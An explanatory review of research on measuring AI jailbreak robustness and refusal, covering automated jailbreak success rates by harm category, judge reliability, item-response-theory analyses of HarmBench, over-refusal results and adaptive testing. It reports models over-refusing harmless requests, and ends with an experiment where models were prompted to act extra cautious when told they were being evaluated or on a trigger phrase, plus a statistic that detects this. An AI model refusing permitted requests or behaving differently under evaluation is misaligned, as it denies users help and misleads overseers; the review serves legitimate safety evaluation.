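In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and 55 subcategories. Franco tried each request on each model with two automated attacks, one that worked in several steps and one that made a single attempt, for a total of 15,652 trials per model. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

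An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20% of the answers it evaluated, while the others confirmed between 58% and 67%, so a success usually required all four of the others to agree. Franco adopted this panel after an earlier panel of three judges proved too lenient. One of those three accepted 99% to 100% of the answers it evaluated.

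Franco gives the number of successes in each category, from which one can calculate the rates over both attacks.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Economic and other crime | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Bias, hate and harassment | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
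| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Misinformation and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Franco says the models' weak points barely overlap, which is fair for the subcategories. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%) and on developing software exploits (21.9%), where both Fable models were almost completely resistant. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%) and white-collar crime (31.7%). Fable 5, the most robust model overall, did worst on misinformation (21.7%).

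Child safety was the weakest category for both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and privacy was among the three strongest for every model, so "barely overlap" is too strong for whole categories.

The order of categories from weakest to strongest can even change within one model when the attack changes, so a tester would need to learn a separate order for each kind of attack. Under the multi-step attack, child safety was Opus 4.8's weakest category by a wide margin, at 18.6%. Under the single-attempt attack, it was at 2.9%, well below cybersecurity at 7.0%.

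The taxonomy has no category for biological or chemical weapons, so the results can't show whether failures on biology predict failures on fraud or harassment. They are evidence only about whether anyone can rank the remaining categories.

### What happens to the inference

Franco's test applied the same attacks, with the same limits on effort, to every request. The share of requests that succeeded in a category is therefore a reasonable proxy for how weakly the developer has guarded it, though it doesn't measure effort in hours.

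Suppose a tester finds that Fable 5 fails 1.7% of the time on economic and other crime and 5.2% of the time on child safety. The tester concludes that anyone who can break the model on crime can probably break it on child safety too. Anthropic then releases Fable 5.1, which fails 13.5% of the time on crime and 5.0% of the time on child safety. The tester breaks the new model on fraud and, assuming the old order still holds, reports that child safety is probably weak too. The tester has now inferred a rarer failure from a more common one, while believing the crime failure was the rarer of the two.

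Many other pairs of categories also reverse order between models. Ten categories make 45 pairs, and by Franco's counts, 17 of them reverse between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 19 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Shuffling the categories at random would reverse about 22. Some of these pairs were nearly tied to begin with, so their reversal means little, but an order that does only slightly better than a random shuffle isn't much use for prediction.

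The order may also go out of date. The multi-step attack's success rate on child safety fell from 10.2% for Fable 5 to 5.5% for Fable 5.1, which Franco reads as a sign that targeted repair works. If developers repair the categories where the last model did worst, its weakest category is the most likely to have moved in the order.

Ranking categories by severity predicts refusal no better. On Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded five times as often on child safety as on intellectual property, where about 98% of attempts failed. A tester who assumed that models are better protected against more severe harms would wrongly infer from a successful child safety attack that copyright attacks would succeed easily.

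The inference holds in a very weak form. Each model failed at least a few times in each category, even Fable 5 on intellectual property, where three of roughly 600 attempts succeeded. If "the model fails on B" means only that some request in category B will eventually work, then a failure in any category of this test correctly predicted failures in all the others. But that prediction would have been equally correct without the first failure, and it does not distinguish a success rate of 0.3% from one of 13.5%.

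### How much of this is error

There may still be a common order, because these differences could come from small samples, ambiguous requests and unreliable judges. This objection is strong against the plain-request results, since one changed response in a category of ten requests moves the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Li and colleagues repeated their study with 13 of the models and many new requests, and the results hardly changed. But that check covered the style of the refusals, such as whether the model apologised, so it doesn't show that the order of categories would repeat.

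Franco's categories are much larger, with about 300 to 1,600 requests each, but the subcategories range from 28 to 599. Franco doesn't give the size of the subcategory with the 45.6% rate. If it had only 28 requests, the margin of error would be more than ten points either way. That rate is also the highest of 165 results, 55 for each model, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Still, no plausible correction would bring it down to Fable 5.1's average of 8.19%.

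A bigger problem for that figure is deciding what counts as a failure. Franco read a sample of answers that all five judges had called harmful and found that about a fifth began like refusals. In one, Fable 5.1 called the request emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts this as a jailbreak because the user still gets the list. Others might call it the kind of advice found in books about abusive relationships. Nobody has checked a large sample by hand to see how many of the successes on psychological manipulation look like this. If many do, the 45.6% partly measures how readily the judges label self-help material as harmful.

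Ambiguous requests can also make a severe category look less well guarded than it is. Franco's child-safety category includes getting round age checks, which succeeded 19.8% of the time against Opus 4.8. Getting round an age check is much less severe than producing abuse material, so the 18.6% success rate for child safety as a whole doesn't measure how often the worst requests succeed. The comparison between child safety and copyright therefore shows that a category labelled severe can be weakly guarded, but it doesn't show that the most severe requests in that category are the ones that succeed easily.

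Comparisons of different models within the same category are more reliable, because all three models received the same requests and faced the same judges. In cybersecurity, 134 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, 4 against Fable 5 and 17 against Fable 5.1, out of about 1,450 each. If the requests were too mild, or the judges too quick to call code harmful, the rate should have gone up for every model. Judges might react differently to each model's writing style, but hardly enough to explain such a large difference.

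The swap between crime and child safety also holds up, though its size is less certain. On Fable 5, 35 of about 2,030 attempts succeeded on crime and 77 of about 1,490 on child safety. On Fable 5.1, 275 attempts succeeded on crime and 75 on child safety. Chance doesn't explain a change that large, but a different attacker might explain at least part of it, because Franco used a newer model to attack Fable 5.1 than was used on the other two models.

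Franco gives three reasons to think that the attacker can't account for the whole difference. First, a stronger attacker shouldn't make a model safer, yet the success rate on child safety fell under the multi-step attack. That is a good argument unless the new attacker was worse at that subject. Second, the two attackers were similar in size and came from the same family of models. Third, Franco says the gap between the Fable models disappeared under the multi-step attack when counting only the requests they answered, but Franco's own results contradict this, with 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done so.

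The overall ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is less certain because it depends on how many judges must agree to confirm a success. Opus 4.8 is less robust than Fable 5.1 if one or two are enough, but more robust if three or more are required. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule, partly because it often returned nothing. It gave a non-empty answer to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1.

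An empty answer is a failed attempt for an attacker whatever caused it, but the cause matters for predicting how the next model will behave. Anthropic built special cyber classifiers for Fable 5, which may explain why cybersecurity went from one of the weakest categories on Opus 4.8 to the strongest on Fable 5. This is a guess, because Franco doesn't report empty answers by category. If it is right, most of the change came from added filters that Anthropic could loosen in a later release.

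Franco also has an interest in the results. Franco heads the lab that built HackAgent, the open-source tool that ran the attacks, and a red-teaming tool looks more useful when it finds more failures. This is a reason to be careful with the totals and with Franco's conclusion that the models are "reliably breakable". It gives much less reason to doubt that cybersecurity and fraud changed places, because the tool's reputation doesn't depend on which category is weak.

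### Over-cautious refusal

A high refusal rate can also mean that a model avoids a whole subject, including harmless requests. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested this on 18 models that can read images. It showed each model pictures of written harmful requests, 100 in each of 12 categories, and asked it only to describe each image. Three language models judged the answers.

Ren and colleagues think the best answer describes the picture and warns about what it contains. They consider a flat refusal over-cautious because the user has not asked the model to carry out the harmful request. Not everyone would agree when the words in the picture are about abusing a child, and they accept that some developers will choose to refuse.

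Nearly all the model families refused most often when the text was about child sexual exploitation or suicide and self-harm. Text about weapons, violent crimes and sex-related crimes also raised refusals, though less. In OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the refusal rate was 25% for self-harm and 7% for child exploitation, but close to zero for privacy and intellectual property. GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama models refused much more widely, with somewhat lower rates only for privacy and intellectual property. GPT-4.1 declined to describe 70% of the harmful pictures, compared with 3% for GPT-5 itself.

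Some of the difference between categories may come from the wording. One of the privacy examples asks for the contents of a customer's shopping cart, which a shop might well need to know, while the child-exploitation example is explicit. The test also used only one task, only pictures of text, and models from 2025 or earlier.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which allows a rough comparison. It declined 80% of direct requests about privacy and all of those about intellectual property and self-harm. When the words were only part of a picture, the GPT-5 family described nearly all the privacy and copyright examples but refused a quarter of those about self-harm. These models seem to respond to what the user wants done in privacy and copyright cases, but they sometimes refuse self-harm cases because of the subject alone.

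When a model refuses a request because of its subject, the refusal may be a poor guide to how well the model resists attackers, who can change how a request looks without changing what it asks for. Appearance did affect GPT-4.1, whose refusal rate rose from 70% to 82% when Ren and colleagues put visual noise behind the same harmful text. They didn't test jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether the categories with the most over-cautious refusals are also the hardest to jailbreak.

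## Whether HarmBench measures one tendency to refuse

The order of categories changes from model to model, but the categories could still be connected by one overall tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is strong in some models and weak in others. If so, a failure on weapons would suggest that the model's tendency is weak, and the tester should expect more failures on fraud and harassment too.

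Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for a single tendency to refuse in the results of HarmBench, a well-known test of refusal. They concluded that one such tendency can't account for the results, but their figures suggest that it comes fairly close, and that requests for copyrighted text cause much of the mismatch.

### The requests, the models and the pass rule

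Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote the requests in *HarmBench* after summarising the usage policies of four AI companies. They chose requests that most reasonable people would not want a public chatbot to fulfil. Of the 400 text requests, 200 are "standard", meaning short and self-contained. Another 100 are "contextual" and come with background material. For example, one gives a profile of an invented voter and asks for an email persuading her that one party had stuffed the ballot boxes. The other 100 ask for copyrighted text.

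The audit covered 398 of the 400 requests, in seven subject domains: copyright (100), cybercrime (67), misinformation (65), illegal activities (63), chemical and biological harm (56), harassment (25) and general harm (22). Fraud has no domain of its own, and the chemical and biological domain includes drugs. The audit can therefore test whether refusals are correlated across broad subjects, but it can't directly test the inference from biological weapons to fraud.

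The answers came from *HELM Safety*, a public leaderboard that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) set up at Stanford. Stewart and colleagues downloaded them in June 2026 and kept the 81 models with complete data, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1. These do not include the 2026 Claude models that Franco tested. The pass rate on HarmBench was 67%. Three other tests on the leaderboard also looked like measures of refusal, but their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to study.

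An answer passed only if both judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, gave it the top mark on a five-point scale. A refusal that included one useful detail could therefore count as a failure. Stewart and colleagues warn that a failure here is only the judges' verdict, and that a different cutoff or HarmBench's own classifier might change the pattern. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, it failed to grade 27% of one model's HarmBench answers, mostly because it refused to, while GPT-4o graded all of them.

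According to *HarmBench*, the Stanford AIMS lab's summary of the same data, the leaderboard sends each request directly, without the attacks used in the original test. The audit therefore covers only plain requests, and its results may not carry over to jailbreaks. Kaiyom and colleagues compared nine models on HarmBench with and without an automated attack. The attack lowered scores by 26% on average and changed the models' ranking, with GPT-4 Turbo dropping from third place to sixth.

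### How one trait would produce the results

Item response theory turns the idea of a general tendency into a formula. For each model and each request,

P(refuse) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) converts any number into a probability. The trait *θ* is the model's tendency to refuse, and it is the same for every request. The difficulty *b* belongs to the request. A model whose *θ* equals *b* refuses half the time, so a high *b* means that the request is hard to refuse, and therefore less guarded. The discrimination *a* also belongs to the request and sets how sharply the chance of refusal rises as *θ* passes *b*.

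If two requests both have *a* = 1, a model with *θ* = 1 refuses the one for a bomb recipe (*b* = −2) with probability σ(3) = 0.95 and the one for a cruel joke (*b* = 2) with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. A tester who sees a model write the joke learns little about whether it would give the bomb recipe, because even a fairly strict model would probably write the joke. A model that gives the bomb recipe probably has a low *θ* and will almost certainly write the joke too.

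Kaiyom and colleagues found a real case of a failure that was uninformative about other requests. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo each wrote an email persuading strangers to send the user money, but refused the other 99 requests in a set of 100 plainly harmful ones, so generalising from the email would have given the wrong prediction for all the rest.

The formula also shows how much a failure adds to what the tester already knew. Suppose *θ* is normally distributed across models, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 16% of models would then give the bomb recipe and 84% would write the joke. Of the models that give the recipe, 92% also write the joke, while only 17% of those that write the joke give the recipe. Predicting the joke from the bomb recipe is therefore very reliable, but largely because most models write the joke anyway. Seeing a model give the recipe raises the estimate only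 from 84% to 92%.

Even if a benchmark measures a single trait, models can differ in which requests they refuse most often. For example, a phishing request might have *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, and a defamation request *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1. A strict model with *θ* = 2 would refuse the phishing request 98% of the time and the defamation request 62% of the time, while a permissive model with *θ* = −2 would refuse them 2% and 18% of the time. The order can't reverse like this if every request has the same *a*, but Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that *a* varied roughly tenfold within each safety benchmark they studied.

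### One trait or several

Five times, Stewart and colleagues hid a random fifth of the answers, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and checked how well each one predicted the hidden answers. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual outcome. A lower log-loss is better. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would score about 0.63.

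| Traits | How the statistical model treats the requests | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same *a* for every request | 0.330 |
| 1 | Separate *a* for each request | 0.470 |
| 1 | Separate *a*, plus a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 |
| 3 | Separate *a*, with one trait per type of request | 0.258 |
| 7 | Separate *a*, with one trait per subject domain | 0.255 |

With three traits, each language model has separate *θ* values for standard, contextual and copyright requests. This version beat the best single-trait version in all five rounds. The change from 0.322 to 0.258 means the typical probability given to the true outcome rose from about 72% to 77%. That is a real improvement, but a single trait and a difficulty for each request already accounted for most of the predictive accuracy.

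Seven traits did only slightly better than three, and Stewart and colleagues prefer the simpler version. They also tried versions with two to ten traits, where the groupings came from the fitting procedure. These all scored about 0.28, so the data show that one trait is too few, but not how many there are.

The 0.470 in the table is odd. The version with a separate *a* for each request includes the version with equal ones as a special case, so its best fit to the same answers can't be worse. Yet Stewart and colleagues report worse fit statistics for it, which suggests that the fitting procedure settled on a poor solution. This problem is common when there are many requests and few models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves and fitted HarmBench separately on each. The 25 requests that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination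 in the other, or 76% once the fit included a penalty on extreme values.

This problem doesn't undermine the case against a single trait. Stewart and colleagues used the best single-trait version in their main comparison, not the one that scored 0.470. The three-trait version also has a lower log-loss than the single-trait version when every request has the same *a* (0.263 against 0.330).

There is still a good case for using a single trait as an approximation. Stanford AIMS fitted the simplest version, with equal *a*, to the same leaderboard data. Given one hidden pass and one hidden failure, the fitted model assigned the pass the higher probability 92% of the time. However, both analyses hid answers at random, so the statistical models were fitted using each language model's other answers in the same domain. A tester who has tried only weapons prompts lacks such answers for other domains,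 so any predictions there depend on how strongly results correlate across domains.

### Copyright and the other harms

Stewart and colleagues estimated correlations between the traits, where 1 means two traits rank the models identically and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but copyright correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Among the seven domains, correlations ran from 0.34 to 0.64 when they involved copyright and were often between 0.65 and 0.85 when they didn't.

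Copyright probably stands apart because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorised the text in training, so a very permissive model that memorised few such texts may still score well. Stewart and colleagues give this explanation, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. HarmBench's original scoring checked whether the protected text appeared in the answer. The leaderboard uses judge models instead, which may be worse at telling a real passage from an imitation.

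If copyright requests were the only reason a single trait fell short, one trait should be enough for the remaining requests. Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright requests and compared a one-trait model with a two-trait model that separated standard from contextual requests. The two-trait model predicted outcomes better in all five rounds, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, which raises the typical probability given to the true outcome by about one percentage point. They accept that this doesn't establish two separate tendencies. They also didn't repeat the comparison with the six remaining subject domains, which would have been more useful to anyone who wants to infer how a model handles harassment requests from how it handles cybercrime requests.

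In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite, that safety is mainly one trait. They gave 61 model configurations 315 harmful requests from 18 categories, in ten languages. The strongest pattern shared across the answers was 7.4 times as large as the next. They attribute the trait to a shared refusal mechanism inside the models.

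The two results can both be right. Copyright, the category that fits worst in HarmBench, is not among Zhang and colleagues' 18 categories. The analyses also had different aims, since one looked for a dominant trait and the other checked whether extra traits improve prediction. Zhang and colleagues' evidence is also weaker than it first appears, because their 61 configurations came from only 16 models run with different sampling settings. On a second set of requests, the ratio was 3.3, barely above their threshold of 3, and they call that result borderline. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also needed more than one trait when they looked at eight benchmarks.

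A dominant trait doesn't mean that the models rank the categories in the same order. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the configurations agreed on which categories were hardest to refuse and got 0.465, where 1 is complete agreement. The average correlation between the orders of any two configurations is therefore about 0.46, and some of that agreement is between versions of the same model. Fraud and harassment were among the categories whose ranks varied most, with the middle half of the configurations spread over ten of the 18 places for each. A model that refuses weapons requests more often than other models do will probably also refuse fraud requests more often than they do, but whether it refuses fraud more often than weapons depends on the model.

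### Differences between OpenAI and Anthropic models

If refusal depends on a single trait, two models with the same *θ* should also have the same chance of refusing a given request, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues could check this. If OpenAI's models refuse the request more often than Anthropic models with the same *θ*, something besides *θ* affects whether a model refuses. This gap is called differential item functioning.

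To look for it, Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by estimated *θ* and compared the two companies within each band. If 8 of 10 OpenAI models in a band refuse a request and 2 of 5 Anthropic models do, the odds of refusal are 8 to 2 for OpenAI and 2 to 3 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 6. The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the evidence from all the bands into one ratio, and a ratio far from 1 is suspicious. They then simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer made no difference. They flagged a request only if its gap in the real answers was bigger than the largest gap in 95% of the simulations.

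Scoring all 398 requests on one trait produced 13 flagged requests. Scoring standard, contextual and copyright requests separately, and matching the models on the trait for each type, produced only one. A second method flagged 17 requests with the single trait and 2 with separate traits. Two models can have the same overall *θ* even if one does better on copyright requests and the other on direct requests, so matching on overall *θ* can pair models that aren't alike.

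The fall from 13 to 1 doesn't mean that the developers' models behave alike once the scoring is right. If one company had trained its models especially hard against cybercrime, matching on cybercrime scores would pair them with equally strong models from the other company, and the effect of that training would disappear from the comparison. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that separate scores can absorb such differences. Someone who wants to infer a failure in one domain from a failure in another needs to know about them.

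The strict threshold also misses smaller gaps. A looser threshold, which should flag about 20 of the 398 requests by chance, flagged 94 under the single score and 50 under the three separate scores, so about half of the flags remained. When Stewart and colleagues matched models by subject domain instead, the main method still found gaps under the strict threshold only in cybercrime, on two requests.

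These numbers come from 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. Models from the same company share training methods, so 11 of them provide less information than 11 unrelated models would. Stewart and colleagues say that this may exaggerate the gaps between the companies.

By contrast, the comparison between closed models and models with downloadable weights produced no flags under the strict threshold, even with a single trait, although the closed models passed 78% of the requests and the others 51%. A group of models can be weaker overall without having an unusual pattern of weaknesses. This gives the inference some support, because an order learned on closed models may hold roughly for open ones. But this comparison also had requests over the looser threshold, 41 of them under the single score.

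### From a model's rank to its failure rate

A correlation between domains lets a tester estimate where a model stands among other models. Assume that the traits follow normal curves, and take a model that is one standard deviation below average in one domain, which puts it behind about 84% of models. If the correlation with another domain is *ρ*, the chance that the model is below average there too is

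Φ(*ρ* / √(1 − *ρ*²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. At a correlation of 0.75, typical of two domains other than copyright, the chance is about 0.87. At 0.40, which is more like a pairing with copyright, it is about 0.67. A tester who knew nothing about the model would say 0.50.

A model only slightly worse than average still counts as below average. At a correlation of 0.75, a model one standard deviation below average in one domain has only about a 35% chance of being at least that far below average in the other. This calculation also assumes the model's trait in the first domain is known. A red-teamer usually has a few failures rather than answers to dozens of requests, and can only guess at the trait, which makes the prediction weaker still.

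These figures don't measure how often models fail. Making every harassment request easier to refuse, by the same amount for all models, would lower their failure rates but leave their ranks and the correlations unchanged. Suppose a model has *θ* = −1 in two domains, one standard deviation below the average model in both, and every request has *a* = 1. If the requests in one domain have *b* = −4 and those in the other have *b* = 0, the model fails on 5% of requests in the first and 73% in the second.

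Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the scores of six leading models from late 2025, on a scale where 1 is safest. Grok-4 scored lowest of the six on both HarmBench (0.40) and SimpleSafetyTests (0.92), a set of 100 plainly harmful requests. A tester who had seen only the HarmBench result could have guessed Grok-4's rank on SimpleSafetyTests, but would have badly underestimated its score.

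A model's rank on HarmBench doesn't always match its rank on other tests either. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65 on HarmBench, far behind GPT-5's 0.98, but came first on a test made from the crowdworkers' attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. All six models scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on that test, so their order means very little.

A model can also be weak in one category by its own standards and still fail less often there than its rivals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which studies assistants that see and hear from the user's point of view, compares each model's rate of unsafe answers for six types of harm with that model's own average. Muse Spark 1.2 had a much lower average than most models but did disproportionately badly on psychological harm. Its average alone would have hidden this weakness, but the weakness doesn't prove that it gave more unsafe answers about psychological harm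 than a model with a higher average.

Item response theory can give an actual failure rate for fraud if someone has already measured *a* and *b* for the fraud requests on other models, and if the new model's *θ* also applies to fraud. That rate applies only to those requests, worded the same way and sent without a jailbreak.

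## Predicting a model's refusals from a few answers

A tester who knows *a* and *b* for a set of prompts can estimate a new model's *θ* from a few answers and then predict the rest. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured these values using answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They kept 5,067 prompts after removing those that produced no usable answers or got the same result from every model.

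### Three patterns in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single trait to each benchmark, which gave every model eight values of *θ*. They then used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of underlying traits, or factors, that could explain why some of the eight values rise and fall together. Among the 134 models with complete scores, one factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two 69% and three 77%. They prefer three factors but accept that their data don't clearly show whether two or three is better.

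| Factor | Benchmarks | What scored the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Text matching |

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. By the formula in the previous section, a model one standard deviation below average on HarmBench has about a 97% chance of being below average on SORRY-Bench. Different teams wrote the two benchmarks, so the tendency to refuse is not specific to one team's wording. But each benchmark mixes many categories, so a high correlation between them doesn't show that a model's answers about weapons predict its answers about harassment.

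The factor also partly measures reluctance to answer. OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench tended to refuse too many of them (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77).

Two benchmarks can both consist of harmful requests and still rank models quite differently. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, shares a separate factor with Health-ORSC, a health benchmark, and that factor correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65. If AdvBench and HarmBench were correlated at 0.65, the 97% would fall to about 80%. Do-Not-Answer, another set of requests that models should refuse, shares a factor with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. That factor is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness, at 0.01.

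The scoring may be part of the reason. All four benchmarks on the strictness factor used language models as judges. The two on the contextual harm factor were the only ones scored by text matching, which typically checks for stock refusal phrases, so a model that refuses in unusual words could score badly on both for that reason alone. Rescoring the AdvBench answers with a language model would show how much this matters, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only the judge prescribed for each benchmark.

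### Choosing the next prompt

Most prompts in a benchmark reveal little about any one model. If a model refuses nearly everything, one more refusal of a bomb recipe is no news. Adaptive testing saves effort by choosing each prompt in the light of the answers so far. The value of a prompt is its Fisher information,

*a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*),

where *P* is the chance that a model with the current estimate of *θ* refuses. The value is highest for prompts that separate models sharply (a large *a*) and that the model is about equally likely to refuse or answer. The test then runs as follows:

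1. Set the estimate of *θ* to 0, the assumed average.
2. Calculate the information of every unused prompt at that estimate and send the model the one with the most.
3. Judge the answer as a pass or a failure.
4. Re-estimate *θ* from all the answers so far, on the assumption that *θ* follows a standard normal curve across models.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out, then convert the result into a predicted score on the whole benchmark.

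Suppose the first prompt has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. If the model refuses, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.52, so a good second prompt would have *b* near 0.5. If the model doesn't refuse the second prompt, the estimate drops to 0.16.

A single answer lowers the standard error of *θ* only from 1 to about 0.75. Ten well-matched prompts lower it to about 0.30 if *a* = 2, but only to 0.53 if *a* = 1.

To check the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly split the models at random, using three quarters to measure *a* and *b* and the rest to test the predictions. Estimates of the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had 18% to 34% less error when based on about ten chosen prompts than on ten random ones. Model rankings based on the chosen prompts had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings.

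The advantage is greatest when the test is very short. It shrank to between 4% and 21% at 25 prompts, and at 50 prompts random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, independently tried the same approach on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each. They took the answers for four of the benchmarks from the HELM Safety leaderboard and ran the other two themselves. In each of 70 to 100 random splits, they held out ten models and compared the ranking from a short test with the ranking from the full benchmark. The table shows how many chosen prompts were needed for a correlation of 0.90, and how well the same number of random prompts did.

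| Benchmark | Prompts in full | Chosen prompts needed | Correlation, chosen | Correlation, best random method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

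On the five benchmarks where the adaptive test reached 0.90, it used 80% to 99.9% fewer prompts than the full benchmark. One of these benchmarks, WMDP, measures knowledge rather than refusal. It is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and a model counts as safe when it gets the answer wrong.

On HarmBench, Spagliardi and colleagues found no benefit from choosing the prompts. They measured rankings, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured mainly the error in the predicted score. The two results seem to conflict but can both be true, because a short test can rank models correctly and still get their scores wrong. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the models varied too little on HarmBench for selection to matter. That is hard to reconcile with the audit by Stewart and colleagues, who chose HarmBench because its results varied enough to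 study. A more likely reason is that HarmBench scores are so spread out that almost any 17 prompts will rank the models well.

AIR-Bench covers 314 risk categories, and six prompts can cover at most six of them. The six prompts still rank models well, which suggests that models that do badly in some categories tend to do badly in many others. This gives some support to inferring failures in one category from failures in another. But the six answers predict only an overall ranking, so a model could rank near the top and still fail badly in any of the 308 or more categories that the short test skipped.

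### When a model breaks the common order

These predictions work only if the new model usually refuses the same prompts that other models usually refuse. A person-fit statistic measures how far one test-taker's answers depart from the pattern expected from other test-takers. Sinharay (2026) explains in *Simplicity Above Elegance* that testing experts use these statistics to look for fraud in exams and careless answers in surveys. For example, a pupil who gets the hardest questions right and the easiest ones wrong may have copied some of the answers.

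Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a common version called *l*<sub>z</sub>. Let *X* be 1 if the model refused a request and 0 if it didn't, and let *P* be the chance of refusal at the model's estimated *θ*. Then

*l*<sub>z</sub> = Σ (*X* − *P*) *w* / √(Σ *P*(1 − *P*) *w*²), where *w* = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)).

Each sum covers all the requests. A surprising answer lowers the total, and the drop is largest where the formula gave that answer the lowest probability. A strongly negative result therefore means that the pattern of answers is improbable for a model with that *θ*, even if the number of refusals is normal.

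Suppose a test has five requests that an average model refuses 90% of the time and five that it refuses 10% of the time, all with *a* = 1. One model refuses all five of the often-refused requests and answers the rest. A second model refuses three of the often-refused requests and two of the rarely refused ones. Both refuse five out of ten, so both get *θ* = 0, but *l*<sub>z</sub> is 1.05 for the first model and −3.16 for the second, whose refusals fit the usual pattern less well.

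Suppose a tester sees only the irregular model's answers to the well-guarded requests. Two failures out of five suggest a permissive model, with *θ* at about −0.9, and the formula predicts that it will refuse a weakly guarded request only 4% of the time. The model actually refuses two out of five weakly guarded requests. The inference from better-guarded categories to less guarded ones fails here because the model doesn't follow the order built into the formula. The bank's assistant with the special fraud filter, described earlier, could easily produce such a pattern.

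To test the statistic, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues changed models' behaviour. They used a system prompt, a standing instruction given before the conversation, to tell the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They worded the instruction plainly, as a persona or with an incentive. It applied to every request, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They used 196 of HarmBench's short, direct requests and flagged a run if *l*<sub>z</sub> was −0.87 or lower.

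| Where the model was extra cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 10 of 11 flagged | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Requests with a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Every request | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The statistic detected 80% to 100% of the selective changes, but with so few runs, a result of 8 out of 10 means the true rate could be as low as about one half. The weakest-category runs are the most relevant because extra caution on one subject resembles the effect of a developer adding a filter for it. Selective changes raised the estimated *θ* by only 0.24 to 0.35, so an overall score would hardly have shown them.

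Caution on every request was much harder to spot, because a model that becomes stricter across the board looks like any other strict model. Uniform changes raised *θ* by a median of 1.69. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues flagged 84% of the uniform runs by comparing *θ* with an earlier estimate for the same model, but an auditor testing a model for the first time can't make that comparison. Uniform caution interferes less with predicting one category from another, since the order of the requests can stay the same, but the model will look safer in tests than it normally is.

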